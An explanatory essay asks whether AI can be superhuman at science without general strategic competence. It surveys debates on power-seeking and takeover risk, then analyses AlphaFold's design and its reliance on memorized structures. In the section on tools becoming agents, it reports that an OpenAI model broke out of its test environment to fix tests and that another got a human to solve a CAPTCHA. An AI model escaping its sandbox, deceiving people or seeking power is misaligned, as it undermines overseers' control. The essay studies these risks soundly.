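# Can superhuman scientific capability be separated from general strategic competence?

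## What the question asks and how the cases will be judged

Some artificial intelligence (AI) systems already do parts of scientific work better than any person can, but they differ enormously in what else they can do. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program, predicts a protein's folded shape from its chemical sequence. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) counts it as superhuman at that one task, more accurate than the most capable scientists. AlphaFold works only on molecular structure and has no way to accept a question about chess or tax. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched in September 2026, is far more general. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model has helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics and ranks it at the top in software engineering, web browsing and operating a computer. Fox Business, in *OpenAI unveils GPT-6 Astra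 with major advances in AI capabilities*, mentions that it also handles everyday tasks involving online forms, customer records and calendars.

Will the rest of science come to resemble the first program or the second? General strategic competence is the ability to form and carry out effective plans in many domains, including ones that involve people, institutions and opposition. Someone who hopes for new drugs and materials but worries about machines that could outmanoeuvre their operators would want scientific capability without strategic competence.

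### How these systems learn

Both programs rest on neural networks. A neural network is a large mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. To train one, engineers feed it an example and compute a single number, the loss, that measures how far its output is from the one they wanted. They then shift every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeat this over a huge number of examples. AlphaFold's core examples were proteins whose shapes laboratories had already measured. Training favours good outputs, but nobody specifies how the network should produce them. Engineers have to work out its method afterwards, often with difficulty.

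A language model is a neural network that learns from text by predicting the next word, or fragment of a word, in a passage. Because the text covers subjects as different as chemistry, contract law and office politics, the network learns about all of them. Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, remarked that training on large amounts of internet text seems a poor way to limit a system's understanding of its own strategic situation. Language models are the best-known example of what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls general-purpose AI, meaning models that can perform a variety of tasks instead of one specialised function. After their initial training, they go through a further round called post-training, which has accounted for a growing share of recent improvement.

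Much of that further round is reinforcement learning, which uses a score instead of a stock of right answers. The system acts, its surroundings return a number called the reward, and training makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, learned partly in this way. The method works best where a program can compute the reward without human judgement, for instance by checking a proof or running code. With such a program, called an automatic checker, developers can run millions of attempts without anyone looking at them.

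A language model on its own only produces text. To have it carry out tasks, developers place it in a loop with tools, where it assesses the situation, takes a step, observes the result and reassesses. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, stress that executing a plan requires much more than writing one. Execution needs extra machinery and somebody to grant the authority to act.

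### Agency, planning, world models and strategy

*The AI Agent Index* (2025) notes that the term "AI agent" has no widely accepted definition, and lists goal-directedness and long-term planning as separate properties. This separation is right because some ordinary systems have one without the other.

Agency means choosing actions because of their expected effects on a goal, over more than one step. A simple reinforcement learner that plays an arcade game has a modest form of agency. For each screen, it estimates the future score that each joystick position will bring and picks the position with the highest estimate. But it never compares sequences of moves, and it cannot predict what the next screen will look like.

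Planning means comparing possible sequences of steps by their predicted results before taking any of them. A route finder, for example, compares routes by their predicted travel times, but someone else does the driving. Planning always requires some model to make the predictions, though that model can be very limited. Carlsmith describes long-range planning in self-driving cars in similar terms.

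A world model is an internal representation that a system can use to predict what would follow from an event or action. A weather forecasting system has a rich world model of the atmosphere, but it doesn't pursue goals or compare courses of action.

General strategic competence cannot stand alone in this way, because it draws on the other three. It can exist without science, as it does in good trade-union negotiators. According to Sienicki and Sienicki, it differs from ordinary problem-solving in that other agents respond to what the strategist does. A competent strategist anticipates those responses, allocates resources, and revises the plan when the first moves fail.

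Carlsmith's three properties make this more exact. A system has *advanced capability* if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that confer significant power in today's world. His list of such tasks includes scientific research, along with engineering, hacking, persuasion and military or political strategy, so a system could qualify through science alone. A system does *agentic planning* if it makes plans from a model of the world and carries them out in pursuit of objectives. AlphaGo qualifies, but a thermostat doesn't, and neither does a language model that writes a business plan on request, unless it produces the plan to promote some objective of its own. The description has to fit the system's workings closely enough that an observer can use it to predict the system's behaviour. A system that can only answer questions may still meet this standard.

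A system has *strategic awareness* if the models it uses to plan represent, with reasonable accuracy, the effects of gaining or keeping power over people and the physical environment. Carlsmith's rough test is whether the system could work out, about as well as a human, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from switching it off. AlphaGo lacks strategic awareness because its models cover only the game of Go.

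General strategic competence here means agentic planning, strategic awareness, and plans that work in many domains and against people who push back. Carlsmith's definition of awareness does not require the plans to work. A system could understand what an extra data centre would do for it and still be very bad at getting one.

### Existence, coverage and competition

The title question runs together three questions that can have different answers.

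The existence question is whether any system can be superhuman at some science and lack general strategic competence. Researchers who classify AI systems usually assume that one can. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces a grid of performance against generality by Morris and colleagues, which lists AlphaFold as "Superhuman Narrow AI" alongside the chess engine Stockfish. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) also treat AlphaFold as superhuman in a single domain, and so do not call it a superintelligence. One good example is enough to answer yes, so a sceptic would have to deny that what the example does is science.

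The coverage question is whether such systems could do all the science people want, or only parts of it. The existence of one such system is little evidence either way. Calculators have been superhuman at arithmetic for decades, but that is no reason to think a larger calculator could do physics. Carlsmith's remarks give some support to both answers. He observes that classifying proteins does not seem to require agentic planning or strategic awareness, "at least at current levels of performance", and allows that most other valuable tasks may turn out the same. But he also includes designing and running successful experiments among the tasks whose structure suits a planner.

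The competition question is whether narrow systems can keep up with general-purpose models, and stay narrow once built. Genewein and colleagues accept that high cognitive capability can in theory come without agency. They still expect the most impactful systems to be autonomous agents, because developers and users will want to reduce the burden of keeping humans in the loop. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) takes the opposite side, at least in its title. It argues that human intelligence is itself a collection of specialised capabilities, so there is no reason to expect the strongest machines to copy the human range. This gives only limited support to the case for narrow AI, because the paper proposes maximising the speed at which a system acquires new skills, and a machine that can learn almost anything quickly will probably not stay narrow for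 long.

A yes to the existence question leaves the other two open. Narrow systems might cover all of chemistry and still lose to general models, because a laboratory that already pays for a general model has little reason to commission twenty specialised ones. Or they might compete well wherever good data are plentiful, without advancing the rest of science. The cost of general models could favour either kind of system. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developing a leading one from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which few organisations can afford, but once built, the same model can serve every field.

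### The stages of scientific work

"Science" also covers several jobs: choosing a problem, forming a hypothesis, designing a test, carrying it out, interpreting the result, and persuading others to accept it. In mathematics the test is a proof, so there are fewer steps in the middle. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, argues that a machine must complete this whole loop to count as a scientist, and that otherwise it is a tool. Even a useful predictor falls well short of this standard, because people define its problem, fix the form of its inputs and outputs, select its training data and decide what success means.

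Some of these stages require more strategy than others. King points out that experiments may be noisy and hard to interpret, but nature does not try to deceive the experimenter, while rivals in business, politics or war may. On that view, a system could form hypotheses, design and run tests, and interpret the results without facing an opponent. But choosing a problem requires judging what matters to other people, and persuading them of the results requires overcoming resistance from referees and competitors. King lists identifying important questions, along with social intelligence, among the things human scientists still do better.

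I would not lean too hard on the honesty of nature, though.

Before starting a two-year experiment on the only available sample, a scientist has to compare it with the alternatives, which is planning even when there is no opponent. A system that learns from published papers also faces a risk of deception that it wouldn't face in studying nature directly, because papers contain what people wanted others to believe.

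### Four questions for each system

Claims about particular systems tend to blur what the machine did with what happened around it. Four questions help to pull these apart.

1. What is superhuman, and against which baseline? A system is domain-superhuman if it beats the best human experts at a stated task or field, whatever it can do elsewhere. Other bars are in use. Genewein and colleagues compare artificial general intelligence (AGI) with the median person, and superintelligence with tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem using the technology of 2010. The humans' tools matter as well. AlphaFold outdoes people who try to predict a structure from the sequence, but as Jedlička (2026), in *Quo Vadis?*, recalls, biologists have traditionally relied on laboratory methods such as X-ray crystallography to determine one.

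2. What does the system itself plan and model? Behaviour can mislead in both directions. AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, executes flexible strategies over long stretches of play, and Carlsmith leaves it open whether anything inside it represents the long-term consequences. A text predictor, for its part, might plan internally without its outputs giving this away. It also matters where one draws the boundary of the system. Carlsmith imagines a company that automates its chief executive with separate modules: one generates plans, another predicts earnings, a third predicts whether human judges would find a plan legal and ethical, and a fourth divides the work. No module is a strategist, but the assembly is.

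3. What do people do around it? King grades scientific autonomy from 0 to 5. At level 1 the system performs one bounded task, and humans define the task, supply the inputs and interpret the result. At level 3 it chooses and runs experiments by itself, within a question and a range of actions that humans have fixed. At level 5 it finds its own important problems. King wants this grade kept apart from capability and generality, since a level 3 system may make an important discovery and a level 5 system may turn out trivial or incorrect work. The human share bears directly on the title question. If people supplied the strategy, the success shows that a narrow machine and competent humans can do science together, which is a weaker result than science without strategic competence.

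4. What can it do outside its domain? The relevant thing is ability, whatever the system's current job happens to be. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) defines narrow AI as AI trained for a specific task or family of tasks, without general intelligence or the ability to transfer what it has learned. A general-purpose model that a mathematics department uses only for proofs does not meet that definition. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, make a related point: the same underlying model can have a hugely different profile as an agent depending on its environment and the tools that developers attach to it. Taking the tools away reduces what the model can bring about and leaves its knowledge where it was. High scores in one field do not settle the matter either, because, as Sienicki and Sienicki note, strong performance on a reasoning task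 does not establish reliable planning, tool use or execution.

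## The argument that hard science requires goal-directed planning

Some AI researchers expect any machine that can do the hardest science to be capable of strategy as well, whether or not its makers want that. Their reasoning starts from the work and not from the machine, so if it is right, it applies to predictors, planners and agents alike. It runs in four steps:

1. Solutions to hard problems are rare in a vast space of candidates.
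2. Finding them takes search, with predicted results steering it.
3. Steering that search is the same skill as steering events in the world.
4. So a system that is good enough for the hardest science is good enough for strategy.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defended a version of this argument in a written debate with Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, in September 2021. Gillen and Barnett's *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes of training* (2024) sets it out more systematically.

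Both versions of the argument concern very advanced science. Yudkowsky agreed that machines already outperformed people at quite a few tasks without being general enough even to attempt a takeover. He was concerned with a feat large enough to stop everyone else from building dangerous AI, and his standard example was designing microscopic machines that copy themselves. Gillen and Barnett picked projects on the scale of the Manhattan Project or a cure for cancer, which occupy many people for years. So nobody in this debate denies that some superhuman capability can be separated from general strategic competence. They disagree about how much science a system can do before it also becomes strategically competent.

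### Rare solutions

Gillen and Barnett call a task hard if it has an enormous number of possible action sequences and only a tiny share of them succeed. To give a sense of scale, a short protein of 100 amino acids, with 20 possibilities at each position, has about 10^130 possible sequences, and very few of them would do any particular job in a cell.

Hard tasks also have goals that people can describe only by the outcome. Nobody can list the steps to a cancer cure. People can only say that it must eliminate the cancer cells and leave the patient otherwise unharmed. The obstacles along the way are also new and unlike one another, so practice on old ones is incomplete preparation.

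The rarity of successful plans proves less than it seems to, because a searcher doesn't have to draw plans at random. If one plan in a hundred million works and each takes ten hours to judge, random search would take about a billion hours, or more than 100,000 years, to find a good one. But a searcher who can tell which of two failed plans came closer to working can improve step by step. Random movements almost never produce a backflip, for example, yet researchers taught a simulated robot to do one by showing people pairs of clips and asking which looked more like a backflip.

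A problem is hardest when good answers are rare and near misses carry no information. Near misses are informative in some scientific problems but not in others. A chemist can see that one catalyst works slightly better than another, but physicists in 1890 had no way to measure how close they were to quantum mechanics.

### Search and its substitutes

A system that will meet many obstacles can work out its responses in advance or work out each one as the obstacle arises. Gillen and Barnett argue that preparing for everything would take a huge amount of computation and would fail at the first obstacle nobody had listed. A system that stores its intended outcome can use it to test responses to any obstacle, including new ones. They therefore expect AI that does hard science to be approximately *consequentialist*.

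In this debate the word has nothing to do with ethics. It describes a system that picks its actions for their results. A goal is consequentialist if, once an observer knows the resulting state of the world, learning which actions led there gives no further information about success:

P(success | outcome, actions) = P(success | outcome)

Curing a patient fits this definition, but always following the laboratory's safety procedure does not, because success depends on the actions themselves. A real system can combine both kinds of goal, and it need not pursue either perfectly. Gillen and Barnett claim only that it pursues outcomes well enough to overcome the obstacles in hard research.

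The need to design experiments strengthens this step. As Yudkowsky pointed out, a scientist designing an experiment looks for a set-up whose results would depend on which hypothesis is true, and that is planning. Scientists also have to notice what they don't know. Gillen and Barnett give the example of Hodgkin and Huxley, who discovered how nerve cells produce electrical signals. Hodgkin and Huxley's experiment was possible because some squid have nerve fibres thick enough to take an electrode, and nobody could have planned it before learning about the squid. A human supervisor could decide what an AI should learn next, but would have to understand the problem well enough to choose, and research would slow to human speed.

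One objection is that learned prediction can replace search. Ngo gave the example of the visual cortex, which recognises objects, apparently without comparing many candidates. Yudkowsky replied that no animal consists of a visual cortex alone. He added that when a cat misses a mouse, its brain changes slightly. Its later pounces may be quick lookups of stored patterns, but those patterns all help it catch mice because past failures shaped them. On this view, a trained predictor still depends on search that took place during training.

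It is fair to say that a trained predictor relies on search done during training, and this helps the objection more than it hurts, because the finished predictor gives answers and cannot search for anything else. However, a network can learn patterns only from examples that somebody has already solved, or from problems that a program can generate and grade, and frontier research often has neither.

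Yudkowsky conceded that a system might prove the ABC conjecture, a famous conjecture about whole numbers, using a huge number of shallow patterns learned through self-play, without understanding mathematics as deeply as people do. He still expected such a system to need an outer program to direct its search. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague and the debate's moderator, admitted that the progress of such pattern-learners had surprised him, but still predicted that they would be unable to carry out the projects he cared about.

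### Planning on paper and planning in the world

Soares argued that searching for a molecule and steering a company take the same skill, because any long plan works only if its parts don't undercut each other. Someone who swaps five oranges for two apples, and then two apples for four oranges, has lost an orange for nothing. A system that avoids such waste over a long chain of steps behaves as if it had a consistent goal, and this ability isn't specific to any one field. Yudkowsky used driving as an analogy. Engineers could in principle build a machine that can drive only red cars, but the first machine that learns to drive red cars will probably be able to drive blue ones too.

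A thought experiment supports the same point without assuming an agent. If every plan for curing cancer were ranked by its chance of working, many near the top would begin by acquiring money, laboratories and influence, because these help with almost any large project. A program that only prints the best plan takes no action in the world, but to find that plan it has to work out how people and institutions would respond.

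Ngo suggested that a planner might be safer if it only described what would work in a hypothetical situation. Yudkowsky agreed that it would be somewhat safer. But the same planner would become an agent, with no change to its reasoning, if someone gave it the actual state of the world as its hypothetical situation and connected its output to machinery.

This reply does not apply to search that stays inside a closed domain. A chess program searches extensively, but the only consequences it can represent are board positions, so nobody can apply it to the outside world by changing its input. Formal proof is similar, since the rules of logic determine whether a proof is valid. Even physical design can work this way. Given enough computing power, a program could simulate every arrangement of a hundred atoms and return the smallest one that works as a logic gate.

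Defenders of the argument accept chess and formal proof as exceptions but say that most useful science is different. A fusion rocket design, for example, is good only if the real rocket flies and its metal holds. One possible solution is to define success inside a simulation that copies the physics but leaves out budgets, governments and possible opposition to the launch. This seems right in principle, but in practice it works only for problems that people can simulate accurately enough to trust the answer, which rules out many problems, particularly in biology.

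Yudkowsky himself ranked kinds of scientific work by how dangerous they are. He put mathematics at the less dangerous end, followed by analysing data from a particle collider that the AI had neither built nor run, and then active science, in which the AI chooses the interventions.

### Better at science than at gaining power

Ngo's main reply relies on the fact that two abilities can draw on the same skill and still differ greatly in strength. He didn't expect an AI that does groundbreaking science to be narrow by current standards, but he hoped it would have a strong comparative disadvantage at gaining power.

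His evidence was the history of our species. Evolution shaped human brains for surviving and competing with other humans, and hardly at all for science. Humans took over the planet before proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Training an AI on scientific problems instead favors scientific ability over the skills that evolution favored. An AI could therefore become far better than people at understanding the world before it became far better than them at seeking power.

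Yudkowsky drew the opposite lesson from the same history. Evolution selected our ancestors for chipping stone axes and outwitting rivals, and the resulting brains could also build nuclear reactors, a very different task that had never benefited any ancestor. Ngo replied that human genes carry little knowledge, so each child has to learn about the world from scratch, which favors a general ability to learn. A neural network stores what it learns in training in its weights, so it faces less of that pressure. Yudkowsky accepted this difference, but it is open to dispute. Most of the human genome appears to do nothing, which suggests that evolution had room to pass on more knowledge if that had been useful.

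The two also disagreed about how firmly training limits a system. Ngo imagined an AI trained on experiments lasting hours or days, which might interpret data brilliantly but fail to keep track of its work after a month because its training had never rewarded a longer memory. Proposals to train AI without knowledge of people rest on a similar hope, that a system will stay weak in subjects left out of its training. Yudkowsky countered with Transformer-XL, a language model that trained on passages of roughly 380 word fragments and then handled about 4,000. The tenfold increase did not surprise Ngo, but it does show that limiting a system's training only loosely limits its abilities.

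Ngo's most damaging objection was that the argument gives no way to tell which tasks require strategy. He took a version of it about curing cancer and replaced the cure with other tasks: beating a chess grandmaster, writing a poem as good as Shakespeare's, proving the Riemann hypothesis, founding a billion-dollar company, and taking over the galaxy. The argument has the same structure each time, but its conclusion is plainly false for chess and, as Ngo granted, very likely true for taking over the galaxy, so strategy becomes necessary somewhere in between.

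One answer was that the danger grows with how difficult a task is and how entangled it is with the real world. Ngo replied that this gives no reason to draw the line at one level of difficulty rather than at half or ten times that level. He was right. Every step of the argument is a matter of degree, so it cannot settle whether any particular science requires goal-directed planning without evidence about actual systems.

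### Many services or one agent

The argument also assumes that a single system does the whole job. Drexler (2019) proposed an alternative called comprehensive AI services, a large and growing collection of systems that each perform some task, including developing new services. *Reframing Superintelligence* defines a service as an AI system that delivers bounded results using bounded resources in bounded time, whereas an agent of the worrying kind pursues open-ended goals with no time limit. Drexler's proposal allows for agents, but only as one class of product among others.

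Drexler uses engineering design as a test case because it looks like a planning task that would require a dangerous agent. He argues that high-level design breaks down into distinct subtasks, none of them agent-like. For example, one service could propose engine layouts, another could predict stresses and a third could estimate costs, while engineers choose among the results. He considers this human involvement valuable rather than a delay.

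He argues that if developers train an adviser on how well its clients end up, they reward it for manipulating clients into the right decision. They can avoid this by training it to predict what would happen if the client took each option.

Drexler argues that a translation system may use extensive knowledge of the world to translate better while its task remains translation. But the task might be the only narrow thing about such a system. Large language models have made this problem more acute because developers now adapt one general-purpose model to hundreds of tasks.

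Modest parts can also combine into a strategist, as in Carlsmith's example of an automated chief executive assembled from modules that were not themselves strategists. Drexler agrees that the conditions for avoiding agent-like behaviour in such collections need further study, and that AI services could help someone build a dangerous agent.

Gwern Branwen, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that services of this kind would lose out to agents anyway. A tool AI only computes and informs, while humans approve and carry out every action. Branwen predicts that tools will be less useful and less intelligent than agents. The first prediction is easy to accept, since waiting for approval takes time. The second rests on the claim that all problems are reinforcement-learning problems. Even deciding which examples to learn from, or how to set up one's own training, is a choice with consequences,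 and a system that learns to make these choices well gets more out of the same computing power.

That may be so, but choosing training examples doesn't require understanding institutions or opponents, so it is a modest form of agency and far from strategy. Another reply is that most of a modern system's ability comes from learning to predict a fixed body of data, and the agent is a thin layer on top. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to use the predictor alone, but it also means that someone else can add the agent later.

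*Tools want to become agents* reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. Suppose someone asks a tool AI for the most economical way to achieve a goal with the resources available. Those resources include the AI itself, which is clever and perhaps able to improve itself. The best plan may then be to stop using it as a tool and let it run the project.

*Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives more recent evidence. OpenAI's o1 model broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests, and another OpenAI model thought up a way to have a human solve a CAPTCHA, an online puzzle meant to block bots. Yudkowsky and Soares take such incidents as signs that training an AI to be more effective makes it more driven. They add that laboratories are deliberately making their models agentic because customers want it.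 But if developers train for initiative, finding it in a model is poor evidence that problem-solving ability produced it.

### A theorem about general agents

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent that succeeds at a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment.

The environment in the theorem has a finite number of states. In each state the agent picks one of at least two actions, and fixed probabilities determine which state comes next. The agent always sees the full current state and can reach any state from any other. An agent is any rule that takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action. A goal is either a sequence of up to *n* subgoals, such as cleaning the kitchen, then the living room, and then returning to the charger, or a choice between several such sequences.

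The theorem's only assumption about the agent is that it is competent. For every goal of this kind, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best chance any agent could have, so δ = 0.1 means at least 90% of the best chance. The theorem assumes nothing about the agent's internal workings or training.

Under these conditions, an observer who knows how the agent would act on different goals can reconstruct the environment's probabilities. If *P* is the true probability that some action leads from one state to another, the observer's estimate is off by at most

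√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With *P* = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.24 for goals of 11 steps and 0.07 for goals of 101 steps. Agents that can manage longer projects must therefore contain more accurate information about their surroundings.

In the proof, an observer offers the agent a kind of bet. Suppose that pulling a lever opens a door 30% of the time. The agent's goal is for the door to open either at most *r* times or more than *r* times in 100 pulls, and its actions show which half of the goal it is pursuing. An ideal agent pursues "more than" when *r* is 10 and "at most" when *r* is 50. It switches at around 30, so the observer can infer the lever's probability from the switching point. A less than ideal agent may switch somewhat too early or too late, and δ accounts for this error.

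Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of the procedure on a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The average error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*, even though the agents failed completely at some goals and so didn't meet the theorem's conditions.

Agents that look only one step ahead are an exception. To have the best chance of opening the door on the next move, such an agent needs to know which lever is most likely to work, but not whether it works 30% or 90% of the time. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent of this kind need not contain any information about the probabilities.

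The theorem does not apply to narrow predictors such as AlphaFold, which do not meet its competence condition because they receive no goals and choose no actions. The converse of the theorem is false, since a system can have an excellent world model without being an agent. Scientist AI, a proposed predictor without goals, depends on that possibility.

For agents, too, the theorem is weaker than the four-step argument requires. It guarantees a model of the environment in which the agent acts. An agent that could reach any goal in a world of chess positions would have a model of chess positions, with no people in it. Richens and colleagues note that they have proved only that the model exists, not that the agent uses it to plan. They also leave open what happens when the agent cannot observe its whole environment, as in any real laboratory. The theorem does suggest that nobody will build an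 agent that handles long and varied projects but knows little about its surroundings. If those surroundings include suppliers and rivals who affect the outcome, the agent will probably have to know about them too.

### What each side expects from the cases

There is little to disagree on about protein-structure prediction. Yudkowsky said in 2021 that AlphaFold 3 would be just as safe as AlphaFold 2, and that if designing nanomachines took only the same kind of thinking, people could perhaps go ahead and do it, but he didn't believe it did. Successful predictors of proteins or materials therefore count against his argument only if they take over work that he thinks requires planning. Even then, if scientists choose the targets and interpret the results, a defender of the argument can reply that the scientists did the planning.

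Specialised theorem provers are a better test. Ngo expected them to far surpass humans without acquiring any goals about the real world. Yudkowsky thought ability would generalise more slowly from theorem-proving than from most other work, and allowed that a shallow prover might never become general. Gillen and Barnett's version of the argument is more vulnerable to this test, because they list the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem alongside the Apollo programme as an example of large-scale science. A system that produced mathematics at that level but could plan nothing else would be evidence against their version.

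The sides' predictions differ more for agents that run experiments. If the four-step argument is right, a system that directs its own research for months should also plan well in fields it never practised. Ngo's view implies that its planning would get worse outside the laboratory, or over periods much longer than training covered. On Drexler's account, a set of bounded services should be able to do the same research, with people choosing the aims. Branwen would expect laboratories that give their systems more control to progress faster than the others.

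Evidence from general-purpose models is the hardest to interpret. Developers train these models on text about almost everything, and then on long tasks with tools, so all sides of the debate would expect scientific and strategic ability to appear together. Finding both in one model therefore does little to show that either requires the other. A more informative test would be to train a model further on science alone and measure whether it improved at negotiation, deception or planning against an opponent. Yudkowsky's position implies that it would improve substantially, while Ngo's implies that these gains would lag far behind those in science.

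## Protein-structure prediction: AlphaFold and its successors

Both sides of the debate about hard science accept that AlphaFold is superhuman at its task and lacks strategic competence. They can still dispute how much of the science it does, and whether its accuracy comes from something like knowledge of physics or from memorized examples.

### How AlphaFold 2 turns a sequence into a shape

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 standard kinds. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein can do in a cell. Reading the order of the amino acids is cheap, and databases hold billions of sequences, but measuring a shape is slow. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that it takes months to years for a single protein. By then, laboratories had determined the shapes of about 100,000 unique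 proteins, and predicting a shape from the sequence alone had been an open problem for more than 50 years.

One approach was to simulate the forces between atoms, but this took too much computation even for proteins of moderate size. Another approach, according to *Starting at Go* (2023), relied on the idea that amino acids that touch in the folded shape evolve together, even if they are far apart along the chain. If a mutation makes one bulkier, for example, a second mutation that makes its neighbour smaller can restore the fit. Two positions that vary together across thousands of related proteins are therefore probably in contact.

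AlphaFold 2 builds on this idea. A prediction takes five steps:

1. A program searches databases for related sequences and stacks them so that matching positions line up in columns. It also looks up measured shapes of close relatives, if there are any.
2. The network turns this input into two tables. One has a row for each related sequence and a column for each position in the protein. The other has an entry for every pair of positions, and comes to describe how the two lie relative to each other in space.
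3. Forty-eight blocks of layers update both tables, and each table feeds the other. The main operation is attention, which updates an entry with a weighted mix of information from other entries. Pairs exchange information in triangles: if A is close to B and B is close to C, then A and C cannot be far apart, so the entries for AB and BC help to correct the entry for AC.
4. A structure module treats each amino acid as a separate rigid piece. All the pieces start at the same point, and the module shifts and turns them until they form a shape. The output is a position for every atom except the hydrogens.
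5. The whole network runs three more times, with its previous result as extra input. It then gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100, which estimates how closely the distances around it will match a measured structure.

The network learned from measured structures, and then from its own most confident predictions for about 350,000 further sequences. Training took about 11 days.

### From CASP14 to 2026

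The Critical Assessment of protein Structure Prediction (CASP) is a contest held every two years. The organisers collect newly measured, unpublished structures and give the entrants only the sequences. At CASP14, in 2020, AlphaFold 2 had a median backbone error of 0.96 ångströms, against 2.8 for the next best entry. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide.

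The other entrants were research groups with their own prediction programs, so AlphaFold 2 beat the best experts at predicting structures. It could not outperform laboratory measurement, because predictions were scored against measured structures. For most targets, though, it was about as accurate as an experiment.

Predictions of single-protein structures have had little room for improvement since then. *Boosting AlphaFold protein tertiary structure prediction through MSA engineering* (2025) compares AlphaFold 2 with its 2024 successor, AlphaFold 3, on 12 single-chain proteins from CASP16. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, AlphaFold 2 averaged 0.825 and two set-ups of AlphaFold 3 averaged 0.830 and 0.838.

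Most of the effort has moved to co-folding, predicting a protein together with the molecules that bind to it. AlphaFold 3 and its rivals first process the input much as AlphaFold 2 does. A second module then starts from random atom positions and removes the randomness step by step, a method called diffusion. AlphaFold 3 did slightly better than AlphaFold 2 on complexes of several proteins at CASP16. However, Elofsson (2025) found in *AlphaFold3 at CASP16* that the difference disappeared when AlphaFold 2 generated very many candidate structures.

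By September 2026 no single model was best at everything. *Co-Folding with a Soup of Representations* (Jang, Kim and Ahn, 2026) tested AlphaFold 3, Protenix, ESMFold2 and OpenDDE on the FoldBench benchmark. The four models predicted an acceptable structure for 74% to 76% of contacts between two proteins and for 48% to 59% of contacts between an antibody and its target. They placed a small molecule correctly in 55% to 64% of cases. Merging the internal tables of all four models raised the best results to 78% for contacts between two proteins and 68% for each of the other two categories. But on small-molecule complexes that resembled little in the training data, the three models with published scores succeeded only 21% to 29% of the time.

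### A run contains no choice of action

AlphaFold takes a protein sequence from the user, performs a fixed series of calculations, and outputs coordinates for the protein's structure. It cannot take other actions during a run, such as requesting an experiment or choosing which protein to examine next. Its training also did not reward it for influencing people, because the loss depended on measured structures and sequences, not on what biologists did with the predictions.

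It is slightly harder to judge whether the network plans, because it revises its answer. Jumper and colleagues trained extra output modules to read off a shape after every block in all four passes, which gave 192 snapshots of each prediction. For the protein LmrP, the final shape appeared within the first few blocks. For ORF8, a protein from the virus that causes COVID-19, the shape changed several times and settled only near the end.

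Jumper and colleagues write that the network "searches and rearranges" parts of the structure in such cases. But the network repeatedly revises a single structure, and it never holds several candidates and predicts where each would lead. The closest it comes to comparing alternatives is at the end, when five separately trained copies of the network each predict a structure and the program keeps the one with the highest confidence. This choice is between finished predictions and affects only which one the user receives. Diffusion models produce several predictions from different random starting points, and users rank them in the same way.

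### Physics or memory

If a co-folding model had learned how atoms attract and repel each other, its predictions should stay accurate for molecules unlike any in its training data. A model that mostly stores patterns would be narrower than its scores suggest, and people could delegate less biological research to it.

Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, tested this by sabotaging binding sites. They started with CDK2, a human protein with a pocket that holds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. They changed the 11 amino acids that touch the ATP in three ways:

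- to glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removes most of what holds the ATP in place
- to phenylalanine, which fills the pocket with bulky, oily rings
- to amino acids as unlike the originals as possible in size and polarity

They then generated new predictions with AlphaFold 3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1. With glycine, all four models predicted the ATP in the same position as before. With the other two changes, they still mostly placed it in or near the old pocket, sometimes with atoms overlapping, which is physically impossible. Masters and colleagues repeated the three changes with AlphaFold 3 on 285 complexes. For each change, the predicted position of the small molecule stayed the same in more than half of the complexes that AlphaFold 3 had originally predicted correctly.

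In physics simulations of CDK2, run as a check on the predictions, ATP stayed bound 61% of the time in the original pocket, 42% with glycine, and never with either of the other changes. The glycine predictions were therefore less wrong than they look, but the predictions in the other two tests had clear errors.

The models did respond to some changes. When Masters and colleagues replaced the negatively charged tail of ATP with positive groups, AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 placed the molecule partly outside the pocket, but only at the highest charge. AlphaFold 3 also placed a sugar gradually farther out of its pocket as they blocked the sugar's hydrogen bonds one by one.

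The input may cause part of the error. A search with the altered sequence probably finds the same related proteins as before, so the network receives almost the same evidence even though the protein can no longer bind. This also confirms that the models rely heavily on a protein's relatives and much less on its chemistry.

Proteins with two stable shapes give more direct evidence of memorization. The review *Proteins with alternative folds reveal blind spots in AlphaFold-based protein structure prediction* (Chakravarty, Lee and Porter, 2024) reports a large test of several AlphaFold versions and two methods designed to find second shapes. These produced both shapes for only 35% of the shape-switching proteins that were probably in the training data.

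The clearest example of AlphaFold 2 reproducing a memorized structure despite contrary evidence in its input is a bacterial protein called RfaH. Part of RfaH can fold into either a bundle of helices or a sheet. The sequences of related proteins strongly indicate the sheet, but AlphaFold 2 predicts the helices, a structure that was probably in its training data. Cfold, a network with the same basic design that was not trained on the helical form, predicts the sheet from the same sequences.

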